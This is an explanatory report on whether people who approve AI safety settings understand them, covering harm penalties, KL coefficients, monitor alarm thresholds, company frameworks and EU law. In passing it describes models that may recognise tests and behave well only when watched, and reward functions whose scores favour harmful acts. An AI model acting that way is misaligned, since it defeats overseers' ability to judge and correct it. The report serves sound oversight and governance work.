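# Checking that human overseers understand the AI safety settings they approve

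## Safety settings, the people who approve them, and what it means to understand one

A safety setting is a number or written rule that fixes how much risk an AI system may run, or how strongly its designers steer it away from harm. Developers, and the organisations that use their systems, choose these settings in advance. A setting might be a rule against releasing a model before certain protections are in place, or a number in a file that a training program reads. An approver is a person who must agree to a safety setting before it takes effect. The approver's signature shows agreement, but it takes a separate check to find out whether the approver knew what the setting would make the system do.

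Approving settings matters more as approving individual actions becomes impractical. AI agents, which carry out long chains of actions on a user's behalf, act too often for a person to review every step. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore recommends human decisions at defined points, with scrutiny that depends on how risky, sensitive or reversible an action is. Someone has to choose those points, and their choice then governs many actions that no person reviews, so a mistake in it repeats until somebody notices.

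### Thresholds and penalties

A risk threshold is a level of capability, probability or harm at which a stated action becomes compulsory. The action may be to stop, add safeguards or alert someone. For example, a threshold might require extra safeguards before release if a model can break into a well-defended computer network without human help. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines the term similarly and allows the threshold to be a number or a description in words.

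Safety settings for the most capable general-purpose systems are mostly described in words. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes companies' published thresholds as largely qualitative or based on capability. A capability threshold concerns what the model can do, not how likely anyone is to cause harm with it or how bad that harm would be. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) therefore treats capability as a proxy for risk that often neglects circumstances outside the model, such as the attackers who might use it.

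The choice of proxy can change whether a model crosses a threshold. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the wording of several companies' thresholds. OpenAI's "High" threshold for cyberattacks depends on what a model can do, such as automating an attack on a reasonably well-protected target from start to finish. Google DeepMind's threshold depends on additional expected harm at a severe scale. The same model can therefore cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's, and an executive used to one kind of threshold may misjudge when the other triggers action.

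OpenAI had to apply its higher "Critical" threshold in August 2026. A model can cross it by finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that early tests of a forthcoming model, Astra, had not ruled out this capability. It tightened security and paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the stricter requirements. The threshold's wording covers what a model can do, so a person who knew only the wording might have expected OpenAI to wait for proof that Astra had the capability.

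The other kind of setting, the penalty parameter, is used in reinforcement learning, or training by reward. The model attempts a task, and a scoring program, a person or another model gives the attempt a numerical score. Over many rounds, the training procedure adjusts the model's internal values so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common and low-scoring behaviour rarer. If the score leaves out something the developer cares about, training cannot supply it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this failure goal misspecification, in which the objective is an imperfect proxy for what the developer wanted.

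A penalty parameter is a number in the training objective (the formula for the score) that sets how much reward the model loses per unit of an unwanted outcome, such as 100 points per harmful act. The formula is usually a measure of usefulness minus a chosen number times a measure of harm. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) writes it as *U* − *λΔ*, where *U* is the usefulness of an action, *Δ* is the concern that overseers register about it, and *λ* is the number someone has to choose. That paper uses the formula to select among possible actions rather than to train a model, but in both uses a higher *λ* makes caution count for more.

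A penalty applies only to the harmful acts that the scorer detects. If the scorer misses some, a larger penalty will not fix that, and an approver who checked only the size of the penalty would not notice the fault.

### Who the approvers are

An executive or board member at a developer approves thresholds and decides whether a model has met the conditions attached to them, often on others' advice. At OpenAI, for example, an internal safety group reviews the evidence and recommends to the company's leaders whether a model is safe enough to deploy. The rule the leaders apply can also need interpretation. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars deployment of a model at the High level until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized".

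An engineer signs a training configuration, the file of settings used to start a training run. It contains penalty parameters alongside settings unrelated to safety. The engineer will usually understand the technical details better than the executive does, but may know less about which harms the company has decided to avoid. Engineers also work under written rules, such as the one in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) for monitoring the company's training runs and tests. When the monitoring system raises its highest-priority alert, staff have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alert is false. If they cannot, the company expects them to pause the activity. Someone who remembered the 30-minute limit but thought the default was to continue would leave the run going.

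An operator sets limits on a deployed system, often one that another company built. Google's customers do this when they build applications on Google's Gemini models. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* uses "safety settings" more narrowly, for a customer's choice of which kinds of harmful content to monitor and at what level to block them, such as "block few", "block some" or "block most".

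The effect of these settings depends on where the operator sets them, so their names alone don't explain it. According to Google's *Safety settings*, the guide to one version of the service, the filters consider how probable it is that content is unsafe, not how severe the harm would be. The guide compares the sentences "The robot punched me" and "The robot slashed me up". The filter might rate the first as more probably unsafe, although a reader might think the second is worse.

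Google's *Safety and content filters*, which covers the company's cloud service, describes settings with similar names but different effects. By default, the cloud programming interface blocks content if either its probability score or its severity score reaches the threshold. The cloud console, a web page for configuring the filters, uses only the probability score. If a passage scores low for probability and high for severity, and the threshold blocks only "high" content, the programming interface blocks the passage, but the console and the service in the other guide let it through. An operator could name the setting correctly in all three places and still be wrong about what it does. The default is also easy to mistake, because both guides give it as "off" for recent models, but a later set of instructions in the cloud guide marks "block medium and above" as the default.

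### Four levels of understanding, on one penalty

So knowing a setting's name or value is a small part of understanding it. Suppose a company trains an agent to sort and move computer files. The agent earns 10 points for each ordinary job it finishes and loses 100 points for each file it deletes that the user wanted to keep. The table gives a question about this penalty at each of four levels.

| Level | Question for the approver | Correct answer |
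|---|---|---|
| Recalling the value | How much does a wrongful deletion cost? | 100 points. |
| Explaining what it does | What is the effect of the penalty? | It lowers the score of any attempt in which the scorer records a wrongful deletion, so training makes such deletions rarer. |
| Predicting behaviour in a new case | A job pays 500 points and the agent cannot finish it without one wrongful deletion. Declining pays nothing. Which course does the objective favour? | Deleting the file, which leaves 400 points. |
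| Noticing that the value is wrong | The next training run will contain many such 500-point jobs, and the company wants the agent to decline them. Should the approver sign for a penalty of 100? | No. The penalty is too small for these jobs. |

An approver could answer the recall and explanation questions perfectly and still approve the next training run without understanding the setting, because the value is on the page and the explanation may be a sentence from the briefing. The question about the 500-point job requires the approver to compare the penalty with what the agent stands to gain, which the briefing left out.

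A person can reach one level of understanding without reaching the levels below it. An experienced engineer may predict behaviour well but explain it badly, and a board member may notice that a value is wrong only because last year's was ten times higher. Questions that test prediction need careful wording, because a trained model does not always do what its objective favours. Training may stop too early, or the model may learn a goal that fits its training examples but goes wrong elsewhere. A fair question makes clear whether it is about the score or the model's actual behaviour. Asking about the score has the advantage that anyone can work out the right answer beforehand.

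Researchers who study whether people understand AI models have devised comparable tasks. In *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) reviewed 97 papers that tested explanations of AI models on human participants. In a common task, forward simulation, participants see an input and predict the model's output. In other tasks, they predict how changing one feature of the input would alter the output, or when the model will be wrong. Predicting when the model will be wrong, called failure prediction, is the closest of these to noticing a wrong setting, but an approver who spots a bad penalty has judged a number that will affect many outputs rather than a single output.

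Being able to predict what the system will do and notice errors matters most for approval. An approver consents to what the system will do later, including in cases that nobody described beforehand, and this consent protects people only if the approver would have refused a bad setting. Manheim and Homewood (2025) similarly hold, in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, that oversight in general fundamentally requires the ability to detect failures, which depends on understanding the system. They also distinguish reviewers who miss a mistake through a slip, which a further review can catch, from reviewers who lack the understanding needed to find that type of failure, which further review does not fix. A second signature therefore adds little when both signatories lack the same understanding.

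To notice a wrong value, an approver also needs to know more than the value itself. In the model that *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* analyses, the *λ* that guarantees safety depends on how much more useful a harmful action can look than the safe alternative, and on how much concern the overseers register about harmful actions. An approver who sees only *λ* cannot tell whether it is too high or too low. Responsibility for catching a wrong value therefore falls on whoever prepares the paperwork as well as on the person who signs it.

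### Understanding, feeling sure and agreeing

Objective comprehension is understanding that a person shows by answering questions correctly. To measure it, researchers need a task that participants can fail. Felt understanding is how well a person says they understand something. Researchers typically measure it with a questionnaire that asks participants to agree or disagree with statements such as "I understand this decision algorithm".

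Rong and colleagues report that felt understanding and objective comprehension often disagree. Across the studies in their review, explanations of a model tended to raise participants' felt understanding but had mixed effects on their objective comprehension. A company that briefs its board and then asks whether everyone has understood is measuring felt understanding, which the briefing may have raised without improving anyone's ability to predict what the setting will do. The evidence is indirect because the studies concern explanations of models, not safety settings. The studies with specialist participants were also often small; one had fourteen medical professionals and another had five radiologists. Engineers who work with penalties every day may judge their own understanding more accurately than these participants did, or may just be more confident.

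Understanding a setting is also separate from agreeing with it. One board member may fully understand the file-deletion penalty and vote against it because the company's customers could not tolerate a single lost file. Another may vote for it without knowing that a large enough reward outweighs the penalty. A check on understanding should pass the first member and fail the second, so a refusal to sign is not in itself a sign of confusion.

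A person can likewise have authority, the power to permit or stop something, without understanding the setting, while the engineer who understands it has no power to delay the run. Manheim and Homewood warn of arrangements in which a human is present as a formality and the system is not built to respect that person's judgement. Testing the person's comprehension would not fix such an arrangement. Accountability, in contrast to both understanding and authority, means having to answer for the result afterwards. An executive can be accountable for a setting without having understood it, and Manheim and Homewood note that meeting the requirements for meaningful oversight does not by itself ensure accountability.

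Two approvers with equal authority might both sign for the 100-point penalty and sincerely say they understand it. If the jobs had been worth 500 points, one would have refused, while the other would have signed anyway. Their signatures and claims of understanding are identical, so we need evidence on whether a check can tell an approver who understands the penalty from one who only thinks they do.

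## Calculating what a penalty or threshold commits its approver to

A check that can tell those two approvers apart needs questions with known right answers. For a penalty parameter, a short calculation gives those answers. Suppose a system earns 1 point for each task it completes, loses *L* points for each harm it causes, and scores 0 if it declines. Attempting a task with probability *q* of harm scores 1 − *qL* on average, which is above 0 when *q* is below 1/*L*. The indifference point, the probability of harm at which attempting and declining score equally on average, is therefore 1/*L*.

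A penalty of 100 puts the indifference point at 1 in 100, so the objective favours every task with a smaller chance of harm. If a million tasks each carried a chance just under 1 in 100, the system would cause almost 10,000 harms and still finish with a positive score. This is an upper limit rather than a forecast, because the tasks may carry less risk. If each carried a 1 in 10,000 chance, they would cause about 100 harms.

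The penalty alone does not determine the indifference point. In the table the penalty stays at 100 while other parts of the objective change.

| Rest of the objective | Indifference point |
|---|---|
| A task earns 1 point and declining scores 0 | 1% |
| A task earns 10 points, like the file agent's ordinary jobs | 10% |
| A task earns 1 point and declining costs 1 point | 2% |
| A task earns 1 point only if it causes no harm | 0.99% |
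| A task earns 1 point at once, the harm comes 100 steps later, and each step of delay shrinks the penalty by 1% | 2.7% |

The last row reflects discounting, a common training practice that counts later points for less. When the 100-point penalty comes 100 steps later, it counts for only about 37 points. The file agent's 500-point job has no indifference point because its reward is larger than the penalty.

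An approver who knows how much risk is acceptable can also calculate the penalty from that risk. If the system should decline any one-point task with more than a one-in-a-million chance of harm, the penalty has to be a million points.

### Indifference points in self-driving research

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, used indifference points to examine published work on training self-driving cars. They surveyed 19 publications and studied the reward functions (the formulas that award points in training) of ten of them closely. Their calculation compares three outcomes:

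*G*(B) = *p* × *G*(C) + (1 − *p*) × *G*(A)

Here *G* is the total score for an outcome. A is a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway, B is leaving the car parked, and C is a successful drive. Solving the equation for *p* gives the chance of success at which driving and staying parked score equally. The tolerated chance of a crash is therefore 1 − *p*, not *p*.

In the paper's worked example, a crash scores −10, staying parked −5 and a successful drive 10. That makes *p* 0.25, so driving scores the same on average as staying parked when there are three crashes for every success. Knox and colleagues then convert the result into kilometres per collision, which is easier to compare with human driving. At the indifference point, the car completes *p*/(1 − *p*) full drives for each crash, here a third of a drive, plus the half-drive that ends in the crash. If a full drive is one kilometre,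 the car travels 0.83 kilometres per collision.

One of the published reward functions, for crossing intersections, gave the car 1 point for getting across and deducted 10 for a collision and 0.01 for every fifth of a second that passed. Knox and colleagues put a successful crossing at 0.8 points, a crash at −10.1 and waiting until the 20-second time limit at −1. On average, the car would therefore score better by crossing than by waiting as long as fewer than about one crossing in six ended in a crash. An approver who compared only the 10 with the 1 might put that limit at about one in ten, because this simpler calculation leaves out the penalty for waiting.

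Nine of the ten reward functions allowed this kind of analysis. Seven scored the drive that ends in a crash higher than staying parked. One of the seven deducted 100 points for hitting a vehicle, but it also awarded points for speed ten times a second. Driving half a kilometre at 60 kilometres per hour earned 18,000 points, and the car still had 16,900 after all the deductions.

The other two had indifference points at about one collision per kilometre and one per 110 metres. Even under the strictest of the nine, a car would have been acceptable if it crashed 2,000 times as often as the paper's rough estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17.

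These were research projects, mostly in simulators, and Knox and colleagues agree that one of them, a racing game, should not have to meet road standards. Knox and colleagues also had to assume speeds and route lengths for several projects, but they expected the overall findings to hold under other reasonable assumptions. That seems right for the seven, given margins as wide as 16,900 points.

These results may stem from how the researchers chose their numbers. All eight teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward function by trial and error until the car drove satisfactorily. This can produce good driving in tests without anyone asking how much risk the formula tolerates. Outsiders could rarely calculate that risk tolerance themselves, because only one of the ten publications fully specified the reward function and the related training settings.

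A penalty large enough to require human-level safety could stop the car from learning. A car that is still learning crashes often, so under a heavy penalty it does best by staying parked, and it never gets the practice that would make it safer. Knox and colleagues say engineers can start with a car that already drives reasonably well, or start with a small collision penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves. They argue that the true value is part of the task's definition, so it should not depend on the learner's current skill. If engineers raise the penalty in stages, an approver needs to see the starting value, the final value and the schedule.

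### Later tests of reward functions

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) turned comparisons between outcomes into a single score. In its driving example, a successful trip is worth 10 points, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A trip with a 10% chance of a crash averages 4 points, so it scores higher than staying parked, although most people would presumably rather stay parked.

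The score compares a person's ranking of outcomes with the reward function's ranking. It runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement. The example has four outcomes, which make six pairs. The two rankings agree on five pairs and disagree on one, so the score is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. An approver who saw only this score would not know that the one disagreement was about whether to risk a crash.

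The score did help specialists choose. Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 people with reinforcement learning experience to pick the better of two reward functions for a simple grid game. Participants chose correctly 65% of the time with only the formulas and an expert's ranking of example games, and 93% of the time when they also had the score. The study was small, and the score requires someone to rank the examples first.

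*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) uses comparisons to choose the numbers in the first place. A person answers "would you rather" questions about invented outcomes, and each answer rules out the values that conflict with it. For the one-point tasks, a question might be whether the person would accept one harm in exchange for 500 completed tasks. If not, the penalty should be above 500, and the next question can offer 750. Each question halves the remaining range, so ten questions narrow a range of 0 to 1,000 to about one point. The paper does not test the method on people.

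A company might instead write down what it wants and ask a language model to produce the formula. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, tested this with Google's Gemini 3 on pandemic lockdown rules, insulin doses and highway driving. Even with an extremely detailed description of the objective, Gemini often wrote a reward function no better than one it wrote without that description. Results were better when Gemini used the description to choose between imagined outcomes and a program then fitted the reward function's numbers to those choices. Newer models may translate descriptions more reliably, but someone who has approved only the description has not yet checked the numbers in the formula.

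### Setting a price or setting a limit

A fixed penalty sets how much each harm counts against the system's score, but not how many harms occur. With *L* at 100, a system maximizing the objective will risk up to one expected harm for every 100 points it earns, so the number of harms depends on which tasks come in. Suppose that 900,000 out of a million one-point tasks carry a 0.01% chance of harm and the other 100,000 carry a 0.5% chance. Both risks are below the 1% indifference point, so the system attempts every task and causes about 590 harms. If the next million tasks are split evenly between the two kinds, the same penalty leads to about 2,550 harms.

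Designers who care about total harm can use constrained optimisation, which maximises expected reward while keeping expected harm within a limit. A common method subtracts *λ*(*H* − *d*) from the expected reward, where *H* is the expected harm, *d* is the limit and *λ* is a multiplier. The training procedure raises *λ* while *H* is above *d* and lowers it, to a minimum of zero, while *H* is below *d*. Like the penalty, the multiplier determines how much reward is subtracted for each harm, but the approver chooses only the limit and the training procedure sets the multiplier.

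Suppose the limit is 600 harms per million tasks. The first million tasks cause only 590, so the penalty per harm falls to zero. In the second million, the system can attempt all 500,000 of the safer tasks, which cause about 50 harms, and about 110,000 of the riskier ones, which cause another 550. It declines the remaining 390,000 riskier tasks. The penalty settles at 200 points per harm because a riskier task, which earns one point and has a 0.5% chance of harm, then scores zero on average.

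A limit also has a drawback, because the system loses no points for an extra harm while the total stays below 600. It therefore has no reason to avoid a one-point task with a 50% chance of harm, which a fixed penalty of 100 would always rule out. An organisation that wants to control both the total and the risk of each action may therefore need both settings. A limit on expected harm applies to the average, so some batches of tasks will exceed it.

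### The penalty for drifting from a reference model

Training for language models often includes a penalty for drifting from a reference model, usually the same model before the current stage of training. Developers use it to stop the model from changing drastically to raise a flawed score. Training aims to maximize the average reward minus *β* times a measure of drift, where *β* is a coefficient that someone has to choose. The usual measure, Kullback–Leibler divergence, is calculated by taking the logarithm of how many times likelier each of the new model's responses is than it was under the reference model, then averaging the results.

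The effect of *β* is nonlinear. In the model that scores best on this objective, the probability of each response is its probability in the reference model multiplied by *e*^(*r*/*β*), where *r* is its reward, and then rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to 1. If one response earns 2 points more than another, the odds in its favour are *e*^(2/*β*) times what they were in the reference model. That factor is about 7.4 when *β* is 1 and about 55 when *β* is 0.5, because halving *β* squares the factor.

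Suppose the reference model has two possible responses to a request and gives the harmful one 1% of the time. The scorer mistakenly awards the harmful response 2 points more than the other. The table shows how often the best-scoring model would give the harmful response.

| *β* | Growth in the odds | Chance of the harmful response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 times | 7% |
| 0.5 | 55 times | 36% |
| 0.25 | 2,981 times | 97% |

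An approver used to penalties on harm could easily misjudge the effect of changing *β*. Halving a harm penalty from 100 to 50 doubles the tolerated risk, from 1% to 2%, whereas halving *β* from 1 to 0.5 makes the harmful response five times as likely. Doubling all the rewards has the same effect as halving *β*, so a team can change the setting's effect without changing the approved number. The table shows the behaviour that scores highest under the objective, and a trained model may change less.

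### What an alarm threshold commits staff to

Alarm thresholds are easy to misread when harmful actions are rare. Suppose a monitor checks a million actions by an AI agent, of which 1 in 10,000 is harmful. At the approved threshold, it flags 90% of the harmful actions and 1% of the harmless ones. That means it flags 90 of the 100 harmful actions and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only 90 of the 10,089 flagged actions, or about 0.9%, are harmful.

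An approver who heard only "90% caught, 1% false alarms" might expect most alarms to be real. If the approved rule required staff to pause the agent at every alarm, they would pause it about 112 times for each harmful action they caught. At ten minutes per review, checking the alarms from the million actions would take almost 1,700 hours.

The rule may still be worth approving. An action that triggers an alarm has about a 0.9% chance of being harmful, compared with 0.01% for actions in general. The reviews are worthwhile if preventing one harm matters more than the effort of 112 reviews. This is the same kind of tradeoff that a penalty of 112 points sets, and an approver can judge it only after seeing the calculation.

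The result also depends on how common harmful actions are where the organisation uses the monitor. If 1 action in 100 were harmful, the same monitor at the same threshold would raise 9,000 real alarms and 9,900 false ones, so almost half would be real. Now suppose a stricter threshold cuts the false alarm rate to 0.1% but catches only 60% of harmful actions. In the original million actions, staff would face about 1,060 alarms instead of 10,089, but the monitor would miss 40 harmful actions instead of 10.

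### A threshold in words: "double the rate of progress"

A threshold written in words needs interpretation before anyone can calculate with it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has had to reword one such threshold twice. The threshold, in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), concerns AI that automates research and development. Anthropic worries that AI which greatly speeds up AI research could make other dangerous capabilities arrive very quickly.

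In February 2026, Anthropic set the threshold at a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". After readers pointed out that the language could be clearer, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged on its policy updates page that the phrase could mean doubling the rate of progress in AI capabilities or doubling researchers' productivity. It had meant the rate of progress, so the April version of the policy referred to "double the rate of progress", compared with the rate Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions to the research.

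A footnote gives the arithmetic. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and their algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain overall. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one. The gains multiply, so the total gain is 9 × 9, or 81-fold. An approver who doubled the 9 would get 18-fold, which is only about 1.3 years' worth of progress. The answer also depends heavily on the starting rate. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a forum post about the company's October 2024 policy, gives a combined rate of 35-fold a year, and doubling that rate would mean a 1,225-fold gain.

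Doubling researchers' productivity would probably achieve less. If it doubled the rate at which algorithms improve, they would become nine times as efficient in a year. With computing power still growing threefold, the total gain would be 27-fold, or a year and a half of normal progress. Even that may be too high, because according to the footnote, doubling the inputs to research does not necessarily double the rate of progress.

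The April wording left another case unclear. If other sources of progress weakened, the field might manage only a threefold gain in a year without AI, but still make its usual ninefold gain with it. Two years of threefold gains make a ninefold gain, so AI would have doubled the rate of progress relative to the rate without it, yet the field would be moving no faster than before. An approver who applied the April comparison literally would say that progress had doubled, while one who looked at the overall pace would say that nothing had changed.

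In the July revision, Anthropic said it would not consider the threshold crossed in such a case. It wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic self-reinforcing improvement, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. If the overall rate of progress is constant or slowing, there may be good reason to expect that trend to continue rather than accelerate. The July wording therefore requires double the rate expected without AI and also double the fastest sustained rate seen before AI contributed significantly. If that earlier rate was ninefold a year, progress would have to reach 81-fold a year, which is two years of progress at the earlier rate in one.

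It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring still greater acceleration if it continues. In April, the policy required only that the trend "could" do so. The policy also counts the threshold as met, whatever the rate of progress, if Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost. An approver who had learned only that a constant rate does not cross the threshold would miss this second way of meeting it.

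Crossing the threshold would not automatically halt development either. If a risk report covered such a model and left out information important to judging the risk, Anthropic would have to get an outside review of the report. It promises to delay development if necessary in certain circumstances, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model and it cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. An approver who calculated the 81-fold figure correctly could still wrongly expect that reaching it would stop the next training run.

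## What company policies, AI law and other industries' rules ask approvers to know

A rule about an approver's knowledge can impose a duty to inform, to train or to verify. A duty to inform requires someone to send the approver a document or hold a briefing, and a duty to train requires someone to teach the approver. A company can fulfil both even if the approver learns nothing. Only a duty to verify requires someone to find out what the approver understands.

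The published rules for AI companies contain many requirements to inform approvers, a few to train them and almost none to check that they understand. Actual practice may differ from these rules, because a company could test its executives without saying so publicly, or break a rule it has published.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic separates the decision to adopt a threshold from the decision about whether a model has crossed it. Under version 3.4 of the policy, in force since July 2026, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the thresholds. The officer is a staff member responsible for carrying out the policy and making judgement calls about what it means. The board approves the changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that acts as a check on the company.

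Decisions about particular models are based on a risk report, which Anthropic has committed to publishing every three to six months. The company's specialists assess the risks and write a draft. Other staff then check it for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too. The report and comments go to the chief executive and the officer, who decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and deployment. They then send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board and the trust.

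The board and the trust must approve the report themselves in one case, when Anthropic's argument for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the claim that its models add relatively little to the danger that other companies' models already create. A director would need to understand that such an argument can succeed even when the total danger is high.

These steps give approvers a good deal of information, including a list of the report's weak points from people who know the subject. No one checks at any step whether the approvers have understood this information.

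The reports are demanding to read. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, the chapter on misaligned models (models that pursue goals their developer did not intend) is more than 65 pages long and argues for eight main claims. One is that severe, pervasive misalignment that the company has not noticed is "very unlikely". Four weaker claims support it, two worded as "unlikely" and two as "somewhat unlikely".

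That is not necessarily a mistake. Several pieces of evidence can together justify a stronger conclusion than any of them does alone, provided they don't share a weakness. The report lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, which could be a shared weakness. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, several pieces of reassuring evidence could be wrong at once. Asking a director which of the four supporting claims would still hold in that case would fairly test whether the director had understood the chapter.

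Anthropic's approvers did not have to follow arguments of this kind until October 2024, when the company stopped relying on tests specified in advance and began to require a reasoned case that a model was far enough from each threshold. One reason was that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. The change probably improved the evidence, but checking whether a director can judge a reasoned case is harder than checking whether they can compare a score with a limit.

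The trust receives briefings as well as reports. In April 2026 Anthropic made regular briefings a formal requirement, and the policy lists their subjects as model training, capability tests, protective measures and risk analyses. It does not require anyone to ask the trustees questions afterwards. The company relies instead on choosing suitable people. When Anthropic (2026) announced that the economist Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, had joined the trust, it said that trustees have expertise in a wide range of areas and own no shares in the company. Experience of a financial crisis may well help someone question a risk model, but it does not show whether that person can interpret a test of a model's ability to do AI research.

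External reviewers assess the report but not the people who approve it. They consider whether the report contains enough information, how strong its reasoning is, where they disagree and how the company could reduce the risks further. They also judge whether Anthropic was right to withhold details from the public version. The policy requires these reviews for some models past the automated-research threshold, and the trust can request one at any time.

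Anthropic requires reviewers to have significant experience with evaluations of dangerous capabilities, and considers it particularly important that they know how such evaluations can mislead. The policy sets no comparable standard for the chief executive, the officer, the directors or the trustees, who make the decision. They can also decide before the reviewers comment, because reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and trust, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days. The company hopes to have the review completed before the board and trust consider the report, and may later require this.

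About once a year, an outside firm checks whether Anthropic kept the policy's main procedural commitments. The policy excludes "substantive outcomes" from this check, so Anthropic could pass because the right people signed and the board received its copy, even if no director could explain the report.

A procedural review can still uncover substantive problems. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy in 2024, it found that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late and had changed some test tasks without first amending the policy, though the wording might have required an amendment. It also found that some evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out what a model can do. Anthropic judged that all these lapses posed minimal risk. Two of them involved wording that the company itself found ambiguous, so an approver could have read the policy carefully and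 still been unsure what it required.

### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI separates the people who examine the evidence from the person who makes the final decision. Under the *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, staff run automated tests with "indicative thresholds", which are scores set in advance to indicate that a model may have reached a dangerous level of capability. The Safety Advisory Group weighs the results with other evidence, judges whether the planned safeguards are sufficient and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a delegate then decides whether to deploy the model and accepts any remaining risk.

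OpenAI gives its leaders considerable power over the group that advises them. They appoint its members for one-year terms and choose its chair, who makes the group's final decisions. They can also decide without involving the group. The framework calls for members with diverse perspectives, but it does not require the leaders to show that they have understood the group's recommendation before accepting or rejecting it.

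OpenAI's framework does describe one test of human understanding. Its list of possible ways to evaluate safeguards includes "empirical studies" showing that users with the relevant expertise reliably understand a monitor's warnings and act on them before significant harm occurs. Such a study would measure comprehension objectively, but in the people who respond to alarms, not the person who approved the alarm threshold. The list also only illustrates what OpenAI might do. The same version of the framework gave lower priority to safety drills, in favour of continuous attempts to defeat the company's own safeguards. Those attempts reveal weak safeguards, but a drill may reveal more about whether executives know what a threshold requires them to do.

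A committee of the board oversees the leaders. Under the framework, it can review their decisions and demand reports from them, but only the full board can reverse a decision. Some evidence of how the committee works in practice comes from an update by Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI's restructuring as a for-profit company with a public mission. It quotes court testimony by the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, that the committee had formally requested a delay to a model twice, and that its requests for information or data had caused delays on many other occasions. Such requests are better evidence of understanding than a signature, since people who ask for missing data have presumably noticed the gap. The testimony does not specify what the committee asked for.

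Not For Private Gain also found no public sign that the committee, whose members are all part-time, has its own staff to help with oversight. Directors who sit on the boards of both the company and the nonprofit that oversees it must attend yearly training on their fiduciary duties, the legal duties they owe to each organisation. A director could complete this training without learning how to interpret a capability test.

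The second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, dates from May 2026 and explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. It refers readers to the older framework for who decides on deployment, and adds that the directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversee the risks for EU purposes. Important changes to the newer framework go to those directors and to the board committee, and its adequacy is assessed at least once every 12 months. It mentions regular staff training, but as a protection against insider threats.

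Two passages in OpenAI's framework would suit a comprehension test. OpenAI must write down why it considers a model's risks acceptable, including the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. An approver who could name those conditions from memory would have understood a good deal. The framework also explains that some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that passing them doesn't prove the model has reached it. An approver might easily assume that it does. OpenAI has to produce the documents, but nobody has to ask the approver about either point.

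OpenAI is changing these rules. In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that the company was rewriting its *Preparedness Framework* because its models were approaching or reaching the framework's critical thresholds. OpenAI said it would "evolve" the framework to cover training as well as deployment, but gave no date. In the April 2025 version, the company said it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported the company's judgment that its Astra model had reached that level for cyberattacks, and Not For Private Gain pointed out the same month that the framework's text still had not changed. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* explained how the company contains, tests and monitors its models.

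According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the *Financial Times* reported that in July OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks, which supplied the approvers with evidence. OpenAI says the team still exists.

Approvers may have very little time to learn what a threshold means once a model comes near it. OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out critical capabilities in Astra. It had reached that conclusion the night before, from evaluations run over the previous few days. Any check on whether its leaders understood the Critical threshold would have had to happen before or during those few days.

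### Google's framework, and the missing rule on penalties

The September 2025 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* follows a similar order. When a model reaches one of the framework's critical levels for misuse, staff prepare a safety case, a structured argument that protective measures have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. Google makes the model generally available only after an internal governance body finds the case adequate. The February 2025 version named examples of such bodies, including Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council. Neither version sets a test for these bodies' members.

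The three companies' frameworks cover capabilities, safeguards and release, but do not specify who must approve a penalty parameter in a training run or what that person should know about it. The closest rule may be in the security section of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which requires staff to document, test and authorise changes to the company's systems, and more than one person to approve changes to critical infrastructure. An engineer could follow that procedure exactly for a penalty of 100 without knowing that the penalty allows a 1% chance of harm.

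### The European Union and California

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is more explicit about what people should understand. Article 4, in its 2024 wording, requires organisations that supply or use AI systems to do their best to ensure that staff who work with those systems have enough "AI literacy". This is essentially a duty to train staff, and under the European Commission's guidance employers do not have to measure what their employees know.

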